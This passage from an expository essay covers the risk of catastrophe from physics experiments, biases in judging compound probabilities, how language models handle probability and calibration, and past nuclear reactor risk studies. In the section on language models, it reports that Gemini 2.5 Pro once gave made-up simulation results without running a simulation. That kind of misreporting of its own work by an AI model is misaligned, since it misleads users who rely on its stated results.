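Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it should settle the matter. They asked what someone would have to believe to approve the collider. If the largest acceptable loss is 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are alive, the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to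 assume this without a substantive argument, and called for experts from outside physics to study the question.

The Earth's survival since the LHC began operating is only weak evidence that the collider has not made a dangerous black hole. Johnson reports that, on Giddings and Mangano's figures, a black hole could take 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there is one extra dimension, and billions of years if there are five or more. Each more powerful collider also needs a new analysis. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculated how many black holes the proposed machine would make and how many the Earth would trap.

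### Whether anyone can estimate the risk given a flaw

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, objected to the two one-in-a-thousand figures. He accepted that a safety paper might be wrong and that nobody could then rule out disaster. But he thought the numbers had no basis and made shaky reasoning look more authoritative than it was. He also thought they gave the impression that one more physics paper might settle the matter, when anyone could object that the new paper might be wrong too. He preferred to debate a general rule, such as banning physics experiments whenever the argument for their safety is less than certain.

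Yudkowsky admitted that his position was inconsistent. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the LHC did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as difficult as "the LHC will not destroy the world" with only about one error.

Some readers disagreed in the online discussion of the essay, then titled *When Not to Use Probabilities*. One argued that it is better to guess two probabilities and multiply them than to guess the product directly. Another recommended picking a number and revising it at the slightest sign that it conflicts with one's other beliefs. A third accepted this for everyday risks but warned that people have much less experience with very small probabilities, so slightly different approaches can give very different answers.

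*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a practical answer to complaints about missing probabilities by comparing warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Those engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Decision-makers must use rough and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against anyone who presents one in a million as the actual risk of running the LHC. It is weaker against the calculation of what an approver must believe, which needs no estimate of P(X|not A). Someone must still judge whether 0.15% is too high. They could compare it with the probability people would give without the argument, but that may not be known much better than P(X|not A). If 30 earlier accelerators had each reached new energies without disaster, the rule of three would only limit the chance of disaster per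 accelerator to about 10%.

### Whether a flaw could lower the risk

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake in a safety argument can make the calculated risk too high or too low, so correcting for it can move the estimate either way. But when the calculated risk is extremely small, almost any value of P(X|not A) is larger, so allowing for mistakes raises the estimate. For the same reason, allowing for mistakes lowers an estimate that a catastrophe is almost certain.

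The LessWrong essay says more generally that weaker evidence should move people less from their prior beliefs. In the election example, the starting point is 50%, so any flaw in the model brings the forecast back towards 50%. But one player's chance in a lottery with a billion players starts at one in a billion, and it can stay there even if someone misunderstands the rules, because they have no reason to think the rules favour that player.

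One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. Physicists joked similarly that quantum mechanics gives the LHC a tiny chance of producing dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man because the LHC's critics had a specific mechanism in published theory.

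Another reader in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the LHC might also produce knowledge that prevents some future catastrophe, and that this is at least as likely as the LHC causing one. The formula gives only the probability of the harm, so deciding whether to ban an experiment also requires estimating what would be lost by banning it.

Many published figures are upper limits. As Johnson notes, a limit of one in a billion means that the risk is no higher than that and may be far lower. The true risk could therefore be below the published figure even after the correction. If the argument for the limit is flawed, however, the risk could be above the limit.

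### Doubting the correction

Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, in which case readers should take safety reports at face value. In the earlier example, the risk is one in a billion if the argument is wrong and one in a million if it is right. The weighted average is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

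Someone could doubt the 90%, and then doubt that doubt, but as with Hume's regress, the weighted average always stays between one in a billion and one in a million. The result does depend on those being the right figures to average. A reader who thinks the risk if the argument is flawed is far below one in a thousand will get a smaller correction.

### What a second argument adds

A second argument can reduce the doubt, although Yudkowsky was right that no physics paper can remove it completely. If two arguments for safety each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If one in a hundred of the flaws in the first argument also undermines the second, that chance is at least one in 100,000. If nothing is known about how the flaws are related, it could be as high as one in a thousand.

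Shared assumptions can sometimes help, as they do in Giddings and Mangano's three layers of argument. Black holes would lose their charge through a process that depends on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about those principles, black holes might survive but would probably keep their charge, and the Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays would then be good evidence that they are harmless. To be dangerous, black holes would have to lose their charge without evaporating. The argument from white dwarfs adds more independent support because it rests on stellar observations and on how gravity acts over larger distances. However, the same two people wrote all three arguments, so a shared habit of thought could affect every one.

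Having more people check the same work may catch fewer errors than expected. Johnson describes an LHC magnet that burst during a test in 2007 because of a design defect. The director of the laboratory that built it said four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to demonstrate a risk while another assesses it. They believe such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but cite no measurements.

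They also recommend testing a model on smaller disasters of the same kind. Astronomers can check a model of asteroid impacts against the number of small asteroids that hit the Earth, but physicists have no small black-hole accidents to check their models against.

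## Experiments on how people and language models judge chained probabilities

Reviewers can check a risk estimate's theory and arithmetic, but the probabilities of its steps usually come from someone's judgement. Psychologists can test that judgement on simple chains with known answers. In most of these experiments, people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many will. Researchers now give language models similar problems and longer chains of mathematical and logical steps.

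### Bets on several events

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes typical choices. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning the marble each time, than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws win with probability 0.48 (0.9⁷), and the single draw wins with probability 0.50. Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet wins with probability 0.52.

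Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates stay too close to the probability of each separate event. People don't adjust far enough down from 0.9 or up from 0.1. The bets' chances of winning differ by only about two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

Tversky and Kahneman inferred from this result that planners tend to be too optimistic, because a plan succeeds only if every stage goes well. They also inferred that people tend to underestimate the risk of failure in a complex system with many parts, such as a nuclear reactor, because it may fail if any essential part fails.

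Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured the size of the error. Volunteers recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon looked at 12 sets of three spinners, each a disc with an arrow and a black sector. They estimated the chance that all three arrows in a set would stop on black. The true chance was 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002, depending on the set. Some volunteers saw percentages instead of spinners, and others imagined that the spinners were a lottery with a $100 prize.

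The probability that three arrows all stop on black cannot be higher than the probability that the least likely one does. Only 22.3% of the volunteers gave estimates that obeyed this rule for all 12 sets, and about 27% broke it for at least ten. Even among the 45% who broke it no more than twice, the average estimate for the sets with a true probability of 0.002 was at least five times too high. These volunteers judged the most likely sets to be about ten times as likely as the least likely ones, when they were actually about 60 times as likely. Most volunteers judged single spinners fairly accurately, so their errors came mainly from combining the probabilities.

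How Fischhoff divided up a probability also affected people's estimates. Three spinners have a combined chance of 0.2% whether their sectors are all about 12.6% or are about 1.6%, 21% and 60%. The more consistent volunteers gave the equal sets about twice the probability of the most unequal ones, apparently because one tiny sector made the low chance obvious. A remote possibility can therefore look more likely when no single step is very unlikely.

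The volunteers also judged all 12 sets together. The chance that at least one set would come up all black was 0.455, and the volunteers' estimates of it were lower than their own estimates for the separate sets implied. But when asked how many sets would come up all black, they overestimated. The more consistent volunteers expected about three times as many as their own estimates implied. Their answers therefore depended partly on how the question was asked.

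These are averages from paid volunteers doing difficult mental arithmetic without feedback. Estimates of a probability of 0.002 have far more room to be too high than too low, so a few very high answers can raise the average greatly. But the problem had already arisen outside experiments, in a survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency that used pairs of spinners to present the risk from hazardous waste, one for exposure and one for death if exposed.

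### The conjunction fallacy

People can make the same mistake on problems that, unlike the spinners, require no arithmetic. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it with a description of Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Respondents who ranked eight statements about her by probability tended to put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

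Undergraduates made this mistake, and so did doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. When Tversky and Kahneman later showed 142 undergraduates only the two statements, 85% still chose the conjunction.

They attribute this to people judging probability by resemblance. They had asked a separate group of 88 students how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category, and 85% ranked her as more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and more like a feminist than either. Adding a detail that fits her description to a category makes her resemble its typical member more, but it also reduces the number of people who belong to the category.

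People can also judge a specific category to be more common than a broader one that contains it when specific examples come easily to mind. Students asked how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel gave a median estimate of 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, gave a median of 4.7, although these include all the "ing" words.

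Another of their experiments was closer to catastrophe forecasting. In 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters at a conference for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The typical estimate was 0.14%. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Their typical estimate was 0.47%. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, so a less probable outcome seemed more likely. No forecaster saw both questions, so none could notice the inconsistency.

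The main dispute is over whether respondents made an error or understood the question differently from the experimenters. Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. When "Linda is a bank teller" is listed beside the longer statement, people may also take it to mean that she is not a feminist. On that reading, the longer statement could well be more probable.

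Tversky and Kahneman tested the second possibility by changing the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and 57% still got the order wrong. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes another of their tests, which avoided the word "probable". A die had four green faces and two red ones, and 125 students chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, but 65% chose the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Any series of rolls containing the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the extra green could only reduce their chance of winning.

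Misreading therefore explains only some of the errors. Wording also matters because people can more easily see that one group is inside another when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men were in each group.

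Researchers once had a more favorable view of how people handle such problems. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments, which concluded that probability theory was a good starting point for explaining how people draw inferences. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that view seven years later. Lejarraga and Hertwig attribute part of the change to how the experiments were run. Participants in the earlier experiments more often learned the odds from experience, while later researchers usually described a situation in words. People who estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe also have to work from a description, because they can't learn the odds from experience.

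### Treating the best guess as certain

People can also go wrong by ignoring the uncertainty in one step when they move to the next. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, studied the idea that people pick the most likely answer at one stage and then reason as if it were certain.

Someone who treats a probable conclusion as certain ignores the weakening of second-hand evidence that Schum studied. In the earlier example of the messenger and the warning sign, they would conclude that the sign probably appeared, then reason as if it certainly had, and put the probability of danger at 9% instead of 0.8%.

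Treating the best guess at each stage as settled before moving on hides more doubt with each added stage. If each of three guesses has a 0.7 probability of being correct, given that the earlier ones are correct, the probability that all three are correct is 0.34. A person who reasons this way will still feel 70% confident at the end.

The same habit can make a risk look too small. Suppose an analyst thinks it 70% likely that a regulator would stop a faulty project. The chance of disaster is 0.1% if the regulator would stop the project and 10% if not. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 3%. If she assumes that the regulator would act, she gets 0.1%, about a thirtieth of the correct figure, because she has ignored the possibility that accounts for nearly all of the risk.

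### When splitting a question helps

Decomposition, which means estimating the parts of an event and recombining them, seems the natural remedy for these mistakes because the analyst does the multiplication on paper and has to state her doubt at every step. The result still depends on whether her list of parts is complete.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch, and gave the seventh 7.8% on average.

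A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starter, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three causes, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%. It gave them only 14% and attributed most of the missing failures to the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. The researchers required the shares to add up to 100%, so leaving out a cause made the others look more important.

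When people estimate the parts separately, the total can instead be too high. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. They argue that people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook or underrate.

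In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested when people estimate a quantity more accurately by estimating several factors and multiplying them than by estimating it directly. In their experiments, 280 people used one method or the other to make 1,078 estimates of quantities with known values. Decomposition helped when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. This makes sense if people know the factors better than the total, since their errors may then partly cancel. If they already have a good idea of the total, multiplying several guesses adds error.

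Their finding gives only limited support to splitting up the probability of a catastrophe. Such a risk is extreme and uncertain, but someone estimating the risk from a new technology may know no more about each step than about the whole, whereas a participant estimating a national total can usually name factors she knows something about.

### Why the errors seem to go in opposite directions

Bar-Hillel found that people overestimate the probability that several events will all happen, while Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. These findings are consistent because the parts combine differently. When every part must happen, multiplying the separate estimates usually gives a lower figure than judging the whole directly, but when any one part is enough, adding the estimates for mutually exclusive parts usually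 gives a higher one. Underestimating the chance of "at least one" event reflects the same pattern as giving the parts too large a total, since in both cases people judge the whole to be less likely than their estimates of the parts imply.

A single habit could produce several of these results. Suppose a person pulls every probability towards the middle, reporting 0.1 + 0.8p when the true probability is p:

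| What she estimates | True value | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent events, each with probability 0.2, judged as one event | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| Four equally likely causes, judged separately and added | 1 | 1.2 |
| Seven independent events, each with probability 0.9, judged separately and multiplied | 0.48 | 0.25 |

In the first row she overestimates a joint event, and in the second her estimates for the parts add up to too much. In the third row, decomposition makes the estimate too low because she slightly underestimates each likely event, and multiplying the estimates compounds those errors. People's actual errors are less regular, but the example shows why decomposition does not reliably make an estimate more or less cautious.

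An analyst may therefore lower her estimate of the risk by splitting one route to catastrophe into more steps, or raise it by listing more routes, without learning anything new about the danger. Yudkowsky calls the first mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Language models on probability problems

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps could help a model avoid the mistakes people make in their heads, but a model may also get the famous problems right because it saw them during training.

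The best models now pass standard tests of the conjunction rule. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule in 50 English-language test items, while Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But all five models broke a less well-known rule, that a larger dose of a cause should not make its effect less likely, in 28% to 33% of cases.

A model that solves the original problem may fail a new version of it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a model called Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. Because all 1,000 answers were to two versions of one problem, they show how sensitive Jev was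 to the wording but not how often it would fail on new problems.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda problem that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. The paper presents the response of OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium", in which features of the original puzzle confuse a model's reasoning about an easier one.

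Written reasoning does help with the calculations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models started with several equally likely hypotheses and updated them on new data. On problems where a formula gave the exact answer, models that answered immediately tended to pick the right hypothesis but assign the wrong probabilities. When they reasoned in writing first, they usually matched the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short.

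A harder problem had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro set it up correctly, and its answer rightly called for a simulation, but in one case it then gave made-up results without doing one. When the researchers let it run code, it ran the simulation and got the right probabilities. The made-up results came after several correct steps, so a reader who checked only the method would not have caught them.

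### Whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident

In most tests of longer reasoning, researchers prompt a model for an answer and a percentage confidence. They group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% and 70% of its answers are correct, the error is 0.2.

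Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, compared low, medium and high levels of reasoning in two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over five sets of questions, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although they warn in the abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, however, accuracy hardly improved and calibration error grew.

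The rise in confidence is clearest on questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level. The preprint *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because none of the answers were correct, calibration error here equals average confidence, so more reasoning made the models somewhat surer of wrong answers. But these questions exclude every case in which more reasoning corrected a mistake.

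*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), by contrast, reports that reasoning models become better calibrated as their chain of thought unfolds. Ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. The examples came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, so the difference between factual questions and problems that reward reasoning doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree.

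*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gives the most striking evidence that more reasoning can make calibration worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash read statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, and predicted how much confidence the panel's experts had expressed in each. As the model's reasoning limit rose from zero to 384 tokens, its average confidence went from 6 to 21.3 percentage points above the experts'. On statements about causes of cancer, the gap rose from 15.6 to 35.6 points. The experts may have been too cautious, and the experiment did not compare the model's judgements with outcomes, so it does not show how often the model's confident judgements were false.

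The claim that longer reasoning causes overconfidence also has much weaker support. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) tested two Llama models on only 47 trick questions. They varied the level of reasoning only for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. They could use just 42% of the responses, mainly because the others lacked a readable answer or confidence figure. If the models tended to omit a figure when they were unsure, the remaining answers would look more confident than the full set.

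Their results also conflict with their definitions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the expected calibration error, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the first measure but not in the second. But at the highest level of reasoning, they report a gap of 0.245 and a calibration error of 0.015. At least one of these figures must be wrong, unless they come from different sets of answers.

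If the gap between confidence and accuracy is the right measure, their results suggest the opposite. Between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. Longer reasoning roughly halved the gap, though the model remained badly overconfident. They propose that a model commits to an early guess and then finds reasons for it, and they saw some wrong answers recur with more reasoning. But they tested only 47 questions, too few to show how common this is.

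Part of the conflict may come from comparing different kinds of confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence that it can solve a question, measured before it starts reasoning, from its confidence that a particular answer is correct, measured afterwards. A difference between the two doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning has distorted the model's judgement.

Asking for criticism can also reduce overconfidence. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked it to look for flaws. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models that improved may not have found the actual errors, because a general reduction in confidence would also help an overconfident model.

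### Detecting errors that carry forward

A model can make a mistake at one step and then reason correctly from it. A checker that judges each step given all the steps before it may approve the later steps, because they follow from the false one.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a method called ARES to prevent this. It begins with claims that the user accepts. A language model estimates the probability that these claims support the first new claim. The method keeps the new claim as a premise with that probability and otherwise drops it, then moves on to the next claim. It repeats the process many times, and each claim's score is the average of its estimated probabilities across the repetitions.

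In one test, a chain of reasoning used a rule that was not on the given list, then applied a rule that was on the list to the result. ARES scored both steps zero because it had already dropped the claim that the second step depended on. Several other methods gave the second step a perfect score.

The table compares ARES, using the model GPT-4o-mini, with the best of seven other methods on each data set. The F1 score combines the share of errors a method catches with the share of its flagged errors that are real. A perfect score is 1.

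| Type of reasoning | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions (PRMBench) | 0.640 | 0.643 |
| Long model-written solutions (DeltaBench) | 0.708 | 0.699 |
| Abstract rules (ClaimTrees) | 0.903 | 0.628 |
| Cooking instructions (CaptainCookRecipes) | 0.633 | 0.589 |

ARES had a large advantage only on the abstract rules, where its score stayed at 0.89 or higher for chains of up to 50 steps while other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. You et al. built these problems to contain errors that carry forward. In the more natural data sets, such errors were less common and not always labelled, so a simpler method did nearly as well. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on the abstract rules.

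The guarantee in the title covers only the error from stopping after a limited number of repetitions. For a ten-step chain, 265 repetitions give a 90% probability that every score is within 0.1 of the value that endless repetition would give. The language model's judgements of support can still be wrong, and You and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are unreliable when those judgements are poorly calibrated.

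A low ARES score also doesn't mean that a claim is false, because the score measures support from the accepted premises, and a true claim may have none. An analyst who used the score as the claim's probability would leave out the same half of the calculation as Hume's early interpreters did. The experiments by You and colleagues tested whether ARES finds errors, not whether 70% of claims with a score of 0.7 are true.

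### Turning step scores into probabilities

Two other methods try to estimate the probability that a final answer is correct. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) treats a partly written solution as either reliable or unreliable. At each point, its tracker first allows for the chance that this state has changed, using the same weighted average that applies to a chain of claims. It then uses Bayes' theorem to update on new evidence, such as the model's stated confidence or phrases in which it corrects itself.

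This often improved the probabilities without helping distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the tracker used only simple confidence scores on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its Brier score was 0.182 better than that of a moving average. But it was 0.107 worse than the best standard alternative on a measure of how well a method ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones. A method can be well calibrated but unable to rank solutions, like a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

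Ranking improved more when the tracker used the text itself. On the hardest problems in one data set (134 questions with four solutions each), using phrases that showed calculation, correction or uncertainty raised the ranking measure by 0.110. The gain was 0.069 against a stricter comparison method. The tests used only mathematics problems and openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Song and colleagues also note that successive pieces of evidence overlap heavily, although the tracker treats them as separate.

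Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, apply a similar model to the correctness of each step. In their method, a later step can also change the probability that an earlier one was correct. On two sets of mathematics problems, the method reduced expected calibration error by 76% compared with the best simple rule they tried. This is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 0.20 to 0.048 or from 0.02 to 0.005, and the first would matter much more to a user.

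### From checkable chains to catastrophes

The longest chains in these experiments are logic or mathematics exercises where someone can check every step. The chains of uncertain events are much shorter, such as seven draws from a bag or three spinners. An argument about a catastrophe may have dozens of steps, few of which anyone can test.

The experimenters also supplied the structure of the problem. Bar-Hillel's participants knew how many draws there would be and that the draws were independent. Someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe has to decide which steps are necessary, how they depend on one another and whether other routes exist. The fault-tree experiment suggests that they will assign too little probability to causes missing from their list. The researchers could detect this error because they knew which causes they had removed.

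Methods that correct a model's confidence also need marked answers to learn from. Song and colleagues fitted their tracker to solutions they had already marked right or wrong. A correction learned from competition mathematics could worsen estimates on another subject.

An analyst cannot simply correct for the biases found in people either. Whether her estimate is too high or too low depends partly on how she divided the question. The size of the error may also change at lower probabilities. People overestimated the smallest chance in Fischhoff's spinner sets, 2 in 1,000, by a factor of five, but this does not justify dividing an estimate of one in a million by five.

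## How past risk models and forecasts compared with what happened

Risk estimates for a reactor or a spacecraft can only be checked against what happens afterwards, unlike estimates in experiments where the answer is already known. Several early estimates for both turned out to be too low, mostly because analysts had overlooked or underrated particular ways the system could fail. Forecasters of human extinction have a much shorter record, which gives little reason to believe one group over another.

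### Event trees and fault trees

The most serious accident at a nuclear power plant is a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and can release its radioactivity. In 1957, a US government report estimated how much harm a large accident might do, but experts did not yet think its probability could be estimated. In 1972, according to Nuclear News (2021), the Atomic Energy Commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. He proposed adding up the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures.

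The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over before it was finished, covered the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States. Those reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a core melt as often as every 67 reactor-years. To support a much lower rate, Rasmussen's team had to calculate it from the failure rates of parts.

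They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows the consequences forward, branching according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces its possible causes backwards. Causes meet at an "and" gate if all of them must occur, and at an "or" gate if any one is enough.

Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if emergency cooling then fails. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a valve sticks. If each pump fails 5% of the time, independently, and the valve sticks 0.1% of the time, the system fails about 0.35% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.001). The probability of a melt by this route is then 3.5 in a million per reactor-year. But if one in ten pump failures comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the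 probability rises to about 8 in a million.

The analyst adds up the results for all the routes, or chains of events, that she has identified. The calculation does not test her inference that she has found every important route.

According to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Rasmussen's team predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way.

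### The review of the error bounds

After a long controversy over the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977, including past critics and defenders, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not say by how much, or whether the estimates themselves were too high or too low.

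Some of the team's choices made the risk look too high. The team did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and it often adopted regulators' cautious assumptions. Other choices, including an inadequate treatment of failures that share a cause, made the risk look too low. The reviewers also criticised the data and statistics, and found the calculations too hard to follow for outside experts to check them properly.

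The reviewers thought that no set of trees could be mathematically complete, and that an analyst could at best show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever was missing contributed little to the risk. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. At the time, that experience covered about 300 reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors, which by the rule of three could not rule out a rate as high as one melt every 100 reactor-years.

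The nuclear industry's side disputed the direction of the study's error but agreed that its bounds were too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the mean estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was understated.

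### Counting core melts

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). The comparison with the prediction depends on which of these to count. The table uses figures from Benjamin and colleagues:

| What is counted | Melts | Observed rate | Compared with the prediction |
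|---|---|---|---|
| Every accident, with Fukushima counted once | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
| The three melts at Fukushima counted separately | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times higher |
| Only accidents from known risks | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times higher |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times higher |

The third row makes the study look accurate, but Benjamin and colleagues leave out Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because their causes were outside the scope of earlier risk analyses. The row therefore tests only whether Rasmussen's team was right about the dangers it had considered, while people living near a reactor need to know the total risk. The last row is biased in the opposite direction because its count stops soon after an accident, which makes the rate look higher than it would over a period chosen in advance.

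One could also argue for leaving out Chernobyl, because it was a Soviet reactor of a design the study did not cover. Counting only the other two accidents over the same number of reactor-years gives an observed rate 2.7 times the prediction.

Three accidents are too few to show whether the prediction was right. If it had been correct for every reactor, the chance of at least three accidents would still have been 4%. The 95% range for the true rate is about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the predicted 1 in 20,000. The record is harder to reconcile with the industry side's view, because if the core-melt estimate had been 12 times too high, the chance of even two accidents would have been about 1 in 500.

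The observed rate is also within a factor of five of the prediction, so it falls inside the study's stated range. This is only weak evidence that the range was wide enough, because a range that is too narrow can still contain the right answer.

The study also changed the risk it was estimating. It found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the probability of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and the industry then dealt with the problem at the affected plants. The later record therefore comes from somewhat safer reactors than those Rasmussen's team modelled.

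### What the reactor study left out

The Three Mile Island accident partly vindicated the study. A history published by the NRC notes that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a core melt. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. However, the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, a possibility the study's estimate did not include. The study's ranking of dangers was good enough to guide regulators' attention, even though its probabilities were unreliable.

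At Chernobyl, the operators caused the accident by taking actions that nobody had included in a risk model. It is easier to estimate how often people will skip a step in a procedure than to list all the harmful things they might do instead.

Fukushima is harder to classify. Benjamin and colleagues call it a known risk, though they acknowledge that others would say analysts had underrated it. An earthquake and the tsunami that followed caused several meltdowns at one site, a common-cause failure on a very large scale. The study had concluded in 1975 that earthquakes, fires and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk, and the reviewers had doubted this. It is therefore generous to count Fukushima as a risk the study got right.

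### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle program flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters with their crews. *Challenger* broke up during the 25th launch, in 1986, and *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in 2003.

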